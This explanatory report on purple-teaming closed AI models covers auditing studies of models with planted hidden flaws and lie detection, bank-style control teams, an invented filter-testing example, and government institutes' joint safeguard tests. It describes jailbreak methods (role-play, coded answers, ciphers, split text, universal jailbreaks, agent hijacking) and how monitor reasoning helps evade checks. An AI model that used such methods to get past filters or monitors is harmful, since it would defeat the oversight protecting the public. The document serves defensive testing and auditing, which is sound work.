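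Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, where the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but it detected the bias in 15 by prefilling with a helper model. No white-box tool helped the agent detect a model's flattery of Anthropic's researchers. With user sampling, the agent detected the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

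An ordinary account scored 35.5 per cent, so these results don't support limiting outsiders to one. A chat window doesn't let a tester write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. These are small permissions that a developer can grant without revealing anything about the weights, and testers should probably ask for them before activations.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, looked for a hidden problem in such comparisons. A white-box tool can seem useful when it has only uncovered something that the tester could have learned by asking. They wrote this as a bound. Let $D$ be the prompts and replies that a tester has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. The most accuracy that the tool can add to the tester's predictions of $Y$ is

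$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the answer beyond everything the tester already has. If it reveals nothing new, the gain is zero, however impressive its output looks.

To test this, they fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by following a secret rule. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

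When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best, with 82 per cent of predictions correct against 79 for the best white-box tool. When they were false, 73 per cent of predictions were correct with the explanations, 75 without them and 79 with the best white-box tool. That tool and the other one that helped both used gradients. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method for reading the model's intermediate guesses gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these tools detected which fact the model was reading but could hardly detect whether that fact affected the decision.

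The improvement was a modest 3 to 5 points, but it grew to about 10 when the agent saw only three decisions. Internal access seems to help testers most when they can't run many queries, as is the case for many outsiders on rate-limited accounts.

Goyal and colleagues measured this trade-off by training small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each network's size, how many queries it got and how much of the audited model it could see. The scores in the second and third rows below are the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

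| Audit | Gain from seeing more of the model | Gain from more queries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, with a large enough auditing network |
| Catching a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input | Score rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 on average | Large at first, little after about 100 queries |
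| Detecting lies by a language model | Score rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then by 0.01 or less for each further layer | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |

The first audit concerns the model's outputs, so seeing more outputs is what helps. In the second, someone who sees only yes-or-no answers has no useful evidence, because a false answer looks just like a true one. The third used four large language models. A detector with one internal layer and 100 transcripts slightly outperformed one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.92 against 0.90). A developer who shared only that layer, the one closest to the output, would have given these auditors nearly all of the benefit for every model except the one from Mistral.

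The detectors were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie the score was no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the drop worse, probably because the detector learned details specific to its training examples. A real red team doesn't know in advance what kind of deception it is looking for, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

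Queries alone can be enough when a model is simple. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients, in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. An AI agent that could only ask for predictions found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Giving the agent the weights of two unaltered models hardly improved its description of them. The agent also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small, and 15 per cent weren't in the model at all. These models take 25 facts about a patient and return a number, and the agent could query them freely. A chatbot that accepts any text is much harder to search this thoroughly.

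### Planted flaws, skill and time

All of these experiments used deliberately trained flaws, and the training method had a large effect on the results. In *AuditBench*, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. That gap is larger than the improvement from the best tool. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the hardest from example conversations, followed by stronger training against confessing.

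Deeper access also helps more with some flaws than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports tests on medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but one of them reduced the auditor's success at finding age bias by 0.21. Planting biases through narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it's unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

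The effect of deeper access is hard to separate from the effect of skill. In *AuditBench*, the agent's score with text completion rose from about 35 to 58 per cent when a helper model wrote the prompts, although the agent's access was the same. When the agent had to write them itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of its runs. This problem may be worse with white-box tools, because their output is long, noisy and hard to interpret. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as agents improve. They may be right, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still reports no clear gain for AI auditors from activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in plain language.

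In the UK game, the blue team was allowed to run the test that would probably have exposed Oak but didn't have time. The game's second stage also came after 160 hours of work on the same models, so some of the progress on Cedar might have come from familiarity with them, though the team credited the fine-tuning results. Real evaluators can have even less time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups got under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators who get deeper access that late may not have time to use most of it.

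These comparisons also focus on the model and provide little evidence about the safeguards around it. None of the experiments measured how much deployment logs help a red team, though Goyal and colleagues list logs and internal documents among the resources their method could cover in future.

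## How does a purple team with an inside contact work?

A purple team for a closed model has four roles: the outside testers, the blue team, the inside contact and a coordinator. The coordinator works for neither side and makes sure that both keep to the agreed rules. Small projects may do without a coordinator or pick the contact from the blue team. That saves time, but it leaves nobody independent to notice if the defenders start steering the test.

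One round of testing goes roughly like this:

1. Both sides agree the rules of engagement.
2. The red team designs attacks and tries them on the public product.
3. The contact runs the same attacks on other versions, such as a helpful-only model or the product with its filters off.
4. The contact returns the model's replies, together with logs of what each filter decided.
5. The blue team changes a defence.
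6. The red team attacks again, using both the old attacks and new ones.
7. The blue team adds the successful attacks to its **regression tests**, which it runs on every later version to check that old faults haven't come back.

Most of these steps come from computer security, and the most detailed written precedent comes from European banks.

### The control team at a European bank

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since 17 January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must do this at least every three years, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Banks can use the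 TIBER-EU framework as a handbook for following them, but only DORA and the Commission's technical standards are legally binding, according to the ECB's guide for supervised banks (2025).

The bank's nearest equivalent to an inside contact is the **control team**, a small group that manages the test. It is made up of employees and sometimes a supplier's staff. The control team chooses the testers, writes the scope, assesses the risks and keeps the board informed. The blue team doesn't know about the test, and the control team must consult the supervising authority before involving any blue team member.

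The control team also has to know whenever a colleague detects the attack. It normally lets the defenders respond as they would to a real intruder, because the bank also wants to test their response. But if they are about to shut down critical servers or call the police, the control team's lead pauses the test and tells them as little as possible. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) requires the control team to work independently of both the attackers and the defenders, and recommends keeping it as small as possible.

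The ECB expects the lead to spend 4 to 8 hours a week on this job during preparation and 10 to 30 during the attack. Its estimates for a whole test add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours for the lead and 250 to 530 for each of the other members. An AI company that asks an engineer to act as the contact on top of a full workload will probably get slow answers.

| Phase | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
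| Preparation | Up to 6 months | The bank sets up the control team, defines the scope and hires the testers |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and how; the control team's lead picks at least three scenarios |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The testers attack in secret and report to the control team and the authority every week |
| Joint review | Up to 10 weeks | Attackers and defenders write reports, replay the attack and hold a purple teaming exercise |
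| Repair plan | Up to 8 weeks, once the authority has checked the reports | The bank summarises the findings and plans its repairs |

The neutral coordinator is the **test manager**, who works for the supervising authority. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), test managers don't run the test and aren't accountable for its outcome, but they see the weekly reports and must approve the plan before the testers can start. They can also invalidate the test, for instance because of foul play or a breach of secrecy. The bank can then continue the test for its own benefit, but it won't get the certificate that lets authorities in other countries recognise the test. Nobody passes or fails a TIBER-EU test, so a bank can lose the certificate for conducting the test badly but not for having weak defences.

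### When testers may get a leg-up

Testers sometimes get stuck. They might spend weeks sending fake emails to a bank's staff without anyone opening the attachment, and so learn nothing about what an intruder could do inside the network. The control team can then give them a **leg-up**, such as a login or access to an internal system, so they can move on to the next stage.

The European Commission allows this when the testers can't advance on their own and have no other reasonable option, including when they are short of time or resources. The testers' plan lists the leg-ups they expect to need, with deadlines. The control team and the test manager must both approve any others, and the testers' final report must list every leg-up they received.

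According to the ECB, leg-ups make up for the testers' unfair disadvantage. Testers have a deadline and can't bribe or threaten anyone, while real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law. A bank can also give its testers information before the attack begins. The ECB says that banks gain more from the test when they share more relevant information, but that they should only share what an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time.

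An inside contact who switches off a filter gives the red team something like a leg-up. If the filter has stopped nearly every attack, the testers know little about the model behind it, and with the filter off they can test the model directly. They need to record the leg-up as carefully as a bank's testers would, because anyone who reads that a red team got instructions for a weapon will want to know whether the filter was on.

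### When purple teaming is compulsory

After the attack, European Commission rules require the testers and defenders to replay together what each side did. The control team must also hold a purple teaming exercise on topics both sides choose.

Purple teaming during the attack is the last resort for a stalled test. It is allowed only in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of damaging data or disrupting the bank's services, and the authority must approve it first. Time spent this way still counts towards the twelve-week minimum.

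The replay is probably the part that AI developers could most easily copy. Before it takes place, the defenders write a report that lists which of the attackers' steps they detected, with the matching log entries. The ECB suggests repeating attacks on the live systems according to how the defence failed:

- The attack left no trace in the logs.
- It left a trace, but nobody recognised it as an attack.
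- It set off an alert that nobody handled properly.
- The defenders responded, but the response didn't work.
- The response closed off the attackers' route but didn't stop them from reaching their goal.

An AI company could sort its failures in a similar way. A filter that never checked a harmful reply needs a different fix from one that checked the reply and classified it as safe. If the filter flagged the account but no employee reviewed it for a week, the company may need more reviewers.

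The bank then writes a repair plan. For each fault, it must give the root cause, the planned repair and the people responsible. It must also describe the risks of leaving the fault alone and, where relevant, of repairing it.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

An inside contact runs attacks for the outside testers, whereas a bank's testers run their own. If the contact uses the wrong settings or doesn't follow up a promising reply, the outside testers may conclude that a good attack doesn't work. Working through a contact is also slow, because a skilled attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. If the contact passed on one message a day, a ten-message conversation would take two working weeks. The testers can avoid much of this delay by sending a program that writes its own follow-up messages, so the contact only has to start it.

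This makes the contact partly a member of the red team, and the bank rules restrict the use of employees in that role. Significant banks can't use their own staff as testers, and other firms must bring in outsiders at least every third test. The ECB worries that internal testers know what the bank can detect and may be less open about what they find. Both concerns apply to an inside contact, though less strongly if outsiders design the attacks.

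Leg-ups also mean something different in AI testing. A bank's testers receive what a patient attacker could have got anyway, so their later success is still fairly good evidence of what a real attacker could do. An outsider can't switch off an AI company's filter, however patient they are. An attack that works without the filter shows that the model will comply, but a real attacker would still have to get past the filter. Success against a helpful-only model is even weaker evidence about real attacks, because the developer never trained that version to refuse.

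Success is also harder to define for a model. A bank's testers try to reach agreed targets called flags, such as control of a payment system, and it is usually clear whether they have succeeded. A model may refuse a request three times and answer it the fourth time. An AI purple team therefore has to run each attack repeatedly, compare success rates, and agree on which answers count as harmful.

The comparison is probably weakest for repairs. Ordinary security holes often come from an isolated mistake that a programmer can correct with a small code change. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, but have made little progress in preventing this. A bank must give the root cause of every fault, but an AI developer often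 can't explain why its model answered one version of a request and refused another.

Computer security also has a few problems of this kind. Spectre, a group of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so defenders block the known attacks and add other layers of protection to make new attacks harder. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends the same approach for AI. It also recommends recording each such weakness as a class, with individual attacks listed under it, so that blocking one attack doesn't make the whole problem look solved.

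The timetable won't transfer either. The ECB estimates that a full test takes about 60 weeks, and a developer can release several models in that time. DORA also gives nobody authority over AI developers, so a neutral coordinator at an AI company has only the powers the company has agreed to.

One advantage AI companies have over banks is that an inside contact can usually run the attacks on a separate copy of the model, where a failure wouldn't affect customers. Banks test live systems, where a mistake could crash a service or corrupt customers' data, so much of the control team's work is preventing such damage.

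### Agreeing the rules before the test

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* lists the two sides' obligations to each other, based on practice in computer security. The "host" is the organisation whose system the red team attacks, here the developer.

| The host's duties | The red team's duties |
|---|---|
| Set out the scope, the kinds of attacker to imitate and the evidence it wants back, such as reports or demonstrations | Help improve the rules from past experience, then follow them and put the host's goals first |
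| Give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection | Test in good faith and stay within the limits |
| Set a disclosure policy that allows publication after a grace period | Report flaws in line with that policy |
| Decide who tells other affected parties about a flaw, and keep the red team informed | Tell them if that is its job, and otherwise consider asking what has happened |

The duty to put the host's goals first makes sense for a firm that a bank has hired to test its defences, but less for outsiders who test a model on behalf of the public. A developer could keep an embarrassing topic out of scope, and a red team that followed the table would accept that. These outsiders should probably insist on choosing some of the topics themselves, or at least on the right to publish what the developer excluded.

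None of the AI papers in the review behind this work reported a pre-engagement stage, when written rules would be agreed. They also didn't report scanning the wider system or analysing it for vulnerabilities. None of the computer-security papers reported an attack on an AI component.

This doesn't prove that AI red teams work without rules. Researchers who download an open model have no host to negotiate with, and others may have signed agreements they didn't describe. But a reader who doesn't know the rules can't tell whether a red team found no problems in an area or wasn't allowed to look there.

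The table doesn't cover working through a go-between, so a purple team with an inside contact needs some further rules. The ECB's requirements for a bank's test plan are a useful starting point. The plan has to list permitted and forbidden methods, expected leg-ups, reporting times and communication channels. For a closed model, the two sides should also agree on:

- the exact version of the model and its filters, and how the contact will identify them;
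- the settings, and how many times the contact will run each attack;
- who decides whether an answer is harmful, and by what standard;
- which logs the contact will return, how soon, and what the contact may remove from them;
- whether the blue team may see the attacks before the contact runs them;
- whom to call if the red team finds something too dangerous to put in an ordinary report.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* gives an example of why the last row of the table matters. Researchers found a way to make a model reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented this, since one company's fix or regression test doesn't protect another company that hasn't heard of the attack.

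### An invented example with 200 prompts

Suppose, using invented figures, that a red team writes 200 prompts asking a chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical. It sends each one to the public product once and gets 4 harmful answers. As in the earlier 2 per cent puzzle, the team can't tell whether the model rarely complies or complies often but has most of its harmful answers blocked by a filter.

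The contact runs the same 200 prompts on the same version with the output filter off, and 80 of them get harmful answers. The model therefore complies 40 per cent of the time, and the filter stops 76 of the 80 harmful answers:

$$\frac{80 - 4}{80} = 0.95$$

This calculation assumes that the model gave the same replies both times, but its replies may have differed because models generate text partly at random. A better method is to have the filter record its decisions without blocking anything, so that both numbers come from the same replies. Even then, with only 80 harmful answers, the filter's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 99 per cent, assuming the prompts were a random sample of possible attacks.

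The logs also show which attacks the filter stopped:

| Kind of attack | Prompts | Model complied | Filter stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wraps the request in a role-play story | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Claims to come from a professional chemist | 80 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Asks for the answer in a code | 40 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 76 | 4 |

Role-play got harmful answers from the model more often than any other method, but the filter blocked them all, so an outsider would see only that none of the 80 attempts worked. Requests for coded answers succeeded with the model less often, but the filter missed 3 out of 10 of the resulting answers. The filter's overall catch rate of 95 per cent depends on how many prompts of each kind the red team happened to write. If all of them had asked for coded answers, the rate would have been about 70 per cent.

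The red team can also see that it should try combining role-play with a request for a coded answer. Role-play worked on the model in 50 of 80 attempts, or 62.5 per cent. If it worked equally well in the combined attack, and the filter still missed 30 per cent of the coded answers, about 19 per cent of the attacks would get through. The testers might never have thought of this combination from their 4 successes alone.

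The blue team has two problems to solve. It could retrain the model to resist role-play, which would take a while, or change the filter so that it decodes answers before checking them. Suppose it starts with the filter and has a new version ready the same day.

The retest should begin with the original prompts, and the red team should run each one many times. If each of the 4 successful prompts worked only half the time, all four would have a 1 in 16 chance of failing if each is tried once, even if the blue team had changed nothing. The contact should also repeat the run with the filter off. If the number of harmful answers drops from 80 to 30, someone has probably changed the model as well, and the team can't credit the filter with the whole improvement.

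The red team then needs new variants, because the defenders have seen the old ones. Suppose it writes 100 prompts using codes that it hasn't shown to anyone, and the model complies with 25 of them. The new filter stops all 10 of the original coded answers but only 20 of the 25 new ones, or 80 per cent. That is better than the earlier 70 per cent, but with so few answers the difference could easily be luck, so the blue team doesn't yet know whether it has fixed anything beyond the attacks it saw.

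Finally, the team has to test the filter on harmless prompts, since a filter could stop every coded answer by blocking all coded text. The test set should include requests that look a little like the attacks, such as a programmer's question about encoded files or a student's chemistry homework. Suppose the old filter wrongly blocked 5 out of 1,000 harmless requests and the new one blocks 30. If real use looked like this sample, a product with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 25,000 more a day. The developer might reasonably decide that the repair isn't good enough to release.

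The blue team should turn all 80 prompts the model complied with into regression tests, including the 76 whose answers the filter blocked. Otherwise, the filter might hide an increase in how often a later model complies. The red team should keep some of its new variants secret for later rounds, because the blue team may otherwise prepare for exactly the attacks it has seen, as defenders did in *Organization Matters*.

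The outsiders can check some of this by repeating their 4 successful attacks on the public product to see whether the released filter stops them. They can't check that the contact ran all 200 prompts, switched off every filter or used the same version of the model as the public product. They also can't confirm the count of 80 unless they see the answers themselves, and the contact works for a company that would probably have preferred a lower number.

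### Open and unannounced exercises

In this example, the blue team knew about the test from the beginning. That let it fix the filter in a day, but it also meant the exercise couldn't show whether the company would have noticed a real attack.

That is why a bank doesn't tell its defenders about the attack beforehand. According to the ECB, a bank that improperly tells them can lose its certificate.

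Open exercises give up surprise so that defenders can learn more about each attack. In a war game, the defenders know which systems the attackers are targeting and try to keep them out. When trying an attack for real is too dangerous, the two sides can use a joint proof of concept to work out whether it would succeed, perhaps with dummy data or a test system. The evidence that defenders learn faster this way comes mainly from experience, such as the joint engagement Dale described, rather than from measured comparisons.

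How much secrecy matters in testing an AI model depends on the safeguard. An automatic filter works the same way whether or not its designers know about the test, as long as they don't adjust it beforehand. A red team can measure a filter quite well in an open exercise if it keeps its prompts secret until after the first run. Secrecy matters more for monitoring and account bans, which often depend on people. An employee who expects a red team this week will look harder at suspicious accounts, and may recognise the testers' accounts and leave them alone.

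A developer can get both kinds of information by running an unannounced phase before the open one, as banks do. The unannounced phase has to come first because the defenders can't forget about a test once they know of it. During this phase, the outsiders would use ordinary accounts with no promised immunity from bans. The contact would know which accounts were theirs and would record how many harmful answers each one got before anyone noticed. This only works if the contact isn't on the blue team. Runs with the filter off may have to wait for the open phase, since the blue team would probably notice the change.

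The contact would also have to watch for overreactions. Employees who believed the attack was real might report the testers to the police or tighten a filter so much that it blocked ordinary customers. The contact could then step in, as a bank's control team would, and tell as few people as possible that the attack was a test.

Secrecy also delays repairs, because the defenders can't fix faults that nobody has told them about. In a bank test, a serious vulnerability could stay open for twelve weeks. The ECB therefore allows the control team to start repairing a critical vulnerability during the attack, as long as it consults closely with the test manager and disrupts the test as little as possible. A similar exception seems necessary for AI models, especially after release, when other people may find the same attack.

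Some defenders also find it hard to cooperate with people who have spent months attacking them in secret. The ECB warns that a blue team may stay defensive at first and asks the control team to keep in regular contact with it. The ECB also advises the attackers to explain their methods fully and acknowledge what the defenders did well. An inside contact who knows both groups would be well placed to help.

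## What happened when government institutes tested safeguards with the developers?

Government institutes have carried out the best-documented joint tests of closed models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. Both work with developers under voluntary agreements, so a company can decline to share a model.

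OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025. Neither used the term "purple teaming". OpenAI wrote of joint red-teaming, and Anthropic wrote that it and the government testers had stress-tested its safeguards together. The two accounts describe three main projects:

| | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
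| Outside testers | CAISI | UK institute | Both institutes |
| Period | July 2025 | May to August 2025 | About a year, up to September 2025 |
| Contact with the developer | Immediate reports of the attacks | Meetings about once a week | Daily channels in critical phases |
| Repairs | Within one business day | Changes to the product, enforcement and classifiers | Patches and one redesign |
| Retest by the outsiders | None reported | Repeated rounds | Continued access to newer versions |

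### Two flaws in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can operate a computer for its user, for instance by visiting websites where the user has an account. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the testers understand the system's architecture. They later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used these flaws to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

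At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. CAISI bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time, which is enough for an attacker who can try it on many users. CAISI also used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws.

OpenAI says CAISI underestimated them, but CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's own engineers did. OpenAI took part in the work and presumably knows, but its account is also the less embarrassing one for the company. If CyberScoop is right, outsiders corrected the insiders' mistake, which would be stronger evidence for the value of joint testing than CAISI correcting its own.

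OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but it doesn't describe the repair or report that CAISI tried the attack again. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness of the model, so a developer can block it by repairing only the software, which may well take a day, and leave the agent as easy to hijack as before.

Of the three projects, this one least resembles the purple teaming described in the previous section. Attackers and defenders shared a finding quickly, and the attackers already knew something about the design. But CAISI attacked the public product, and OpenAI mentions no logs, special versions or joint planning of attacks.

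### OpenAI's biological safeguards

The UK institute's work with OpenAI comes much closer. Its testers looked for **universal jailbreaks**, attack methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. These are particularly worrying in biology, because someone trying to make a weapon would need answers to many questions and could use the same method for each.

OpenAI gave the testers access to unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It also switched off selected protections so that they could attack one part of the system at a time. That would let them measure the model's compliance and the filters' catch rate separately, but OpenAI published neither figure.

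The most unusual item was the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, which are models that check conversations for signs of misuse. Ordinary users, including malicious ones, can't see this reasoning. A tester who reads it can learn why a monitor let something through, or what it treated as a sign of misuse, and plan the next attempt accordingly.

The testers attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. Technical staff from both sides met to work through particular problems, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings. This is part of an inside contact's job, but OpenAI doesn't describe one designated employee who did it, and the testers seem to have run the attacks themselves.

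The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies and train some classifiers further. For example, the testers found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitors, partly by hand and partly with automated methods. OpenAI used the set to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. The later rounds, in which the testers could bring new attacks, are better evidence of improvement than that measurement.

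Testing the whole product also exposed configuration mistakes by OpenAI that let harmful material enter or leave through some routes without triggering moderation. Even full access to the model's weights wouldn't have revealed these mistakes, because they were in the connections around the model. But a patient outsider using the finished product might have noticed them.

OpenAI reports that the UK institute concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

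This is still a prediction, because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers. Counting flags is a sensible way to make up for that, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said how many flags the testers set off and how many normally lead to a ban. An attacker might also spread the work over several accounts, and the published description doesn't say whether anyone tested for this.

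We also cannot credit the whole improvement to the UK institute, because OpenAI ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, with more than 5,000 hours of work, and used other outside partners. One of these, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. FAR.AI criticised OpenAI for relying heavily on monitoring while the agent reasons and uses tools, which could become a single point of failure. The UK institute made more than a dozen reports, but it had months to test rather than 40 hours.

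### Anthropic's classifiers

US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They ran these tests on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the collaboration began with consultations and grew into ongoing access at several stages of model development.

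The testers received versions of the models with different levels of protection, from no safeguards to the full set. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to stronger defences. Helpful-only versions also made scoring more precise. A jailbroken model sometimes gives an answer that sounds alarming but contains little useful information, and testers can judge this better if they know how the same model answers without safeguards.

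Anthropic also showed the testers the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks anything scoring above 0.5, and rewording an attack lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. An ordinary user would see two refusals, but a tester who sees the scores knows the rewording helped and can continue in that direction. Token probabilities help in the same way when the target is the model itself.

Anthropic shared more documentation with the testers than most outsiders could expect. The documents covered the safeguards' design, vulnerabilities Anthropic already knew about, and the specific requests its policy prohibited, with the criteria for judging answers. The testers therefore didn't need to spend time rediscovering known flaws or guessing what would count as a success.

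The government testers found several kinds of weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Some attacks used false annotations to get harmful text past the classifiers completely, and Anthropic patched these. Others disguised requests with ciphers or substituted characters, or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

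One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's usual detection missed. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that example. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends treating weaknesses as classes, and this is the clearest case of a developer doing so after a joint test.

It's hard to tell how well the repairs worked, because Anthropic gives no success rates for the attacks before or after them, and no figure for harmless requests that the stronger classifiers wrongly block. It says the classifiers can now recognise disguised content "regardless of encoding method", which is a very strong claim to make without publishing a test on ciphers the defenders hadn't seen. Such a test may well exist, since the testers got access to newer versions.

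This is probably the fullest publicly documented example of purple teaming, because attackers and defenders shared plans of the defences, live results and known faults, and repeated the work as the system changed. As in the tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the testers had direct access to much of this, so the project gives little evidence about how well a go-between works.

Anthropic also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to develop a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear weapons. The agency contributed its knowledge of the subject, and Anthropic did the engineering. Anthropic has deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic and says that early data suggest it works well on real conversations.

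### What the institutes themselves published

The institutes have published very little about this testing. The AI Security Institute issued a post of a few paragraphs confirming that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It referred readers to the companies for the findings. CAISI did the same two weeks later, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

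Neither institute's account contradicts the companies, but NIST divides the work differently from OpenAI. NIST says CAISI completed its evaluations in partnership with the UK institute. OpenAI describes two separate projects, with CAISI attacking the agent and the UK institute attacking the biological safeguards. Both descriptions could be true if the institutes shared methods or staff. Anthropic doesn't say which institute found which flaw, so outsiders can't tell what each contributed to its tests.

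The institutes also describe their purposes differently. NIST presents CAISI's job as protecting American companies and their innovations from security risks. The UK institute wants to help developers too, but it also tests models so that governments understand the risks. A tester that informs governments has more reason to care about flaws that remain after repairs, but neither institute's post lists any.

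### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for joint research and for evaluations before and after release. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which could be useful if the test questions would reveal secrets. Experts from other parts of the US government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

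CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that their developers hadn't released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI can assess abilities relevant to national security. The blue team can learn from such a test how much it has to protect against, but not where its defences fail, so the evaluations shouldn't all be counted as purple-team exercises.

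Some of the 40 probably did test safeguards, since CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic came earlier. NIST doesn't say how many did, what they found or what the developers changed. It says only that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

Microsoft's agreements are more clearly about defences. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it will work with both institutes to test its most advanced models and assess their safeguards. It plans to develop shared datasets and procedures with NIST to make adversarial tests easier to repeat. It will also work with the UK institute to study how to measure whether safeguards work, and how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations.

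These were plans, and Microsoft reported no findings with them. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* says Google and xAI will also give their models to the UK institute. But NIST's announcement covers only CAISI, and Microsoft describes only its own agreement with the UK institute.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

The clearest joint test of 2026 went less well for the developer, OpenAI. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI tested the model's hacking and biology abilities and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model and its safety tests. The UK institute separately tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks.

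The institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reported. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer exchanges where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

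The test therefore has most of the features of purple teaming. The developer supplied the target requests, outsiders attacked, and the defenders made repairs. The only missing step is the last one, checking whether the repairs worked. The public knows that outsiders broke one version of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but has no independent result for the version that followed.

Those six hours and the claim that OpenAI's biological safeguards had become hard to break by August 2025 involve safeguards on different models against different kinds of misuse, so comparing them doesn't show that the safeguards got worse. It does suggest that developers can't assume progress in one field will carry over to another.

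OpenAI has described the full cycle of attack, repair and retest for later models, mostly as work it does itself. For GPT-5.6, it used both outside and in-house testers, and ran more than 700,000 chip-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, reduces the problem and tests again. But a company retesting its own repair gives outsiders less assurance than an attacker who comes back with new ideas.

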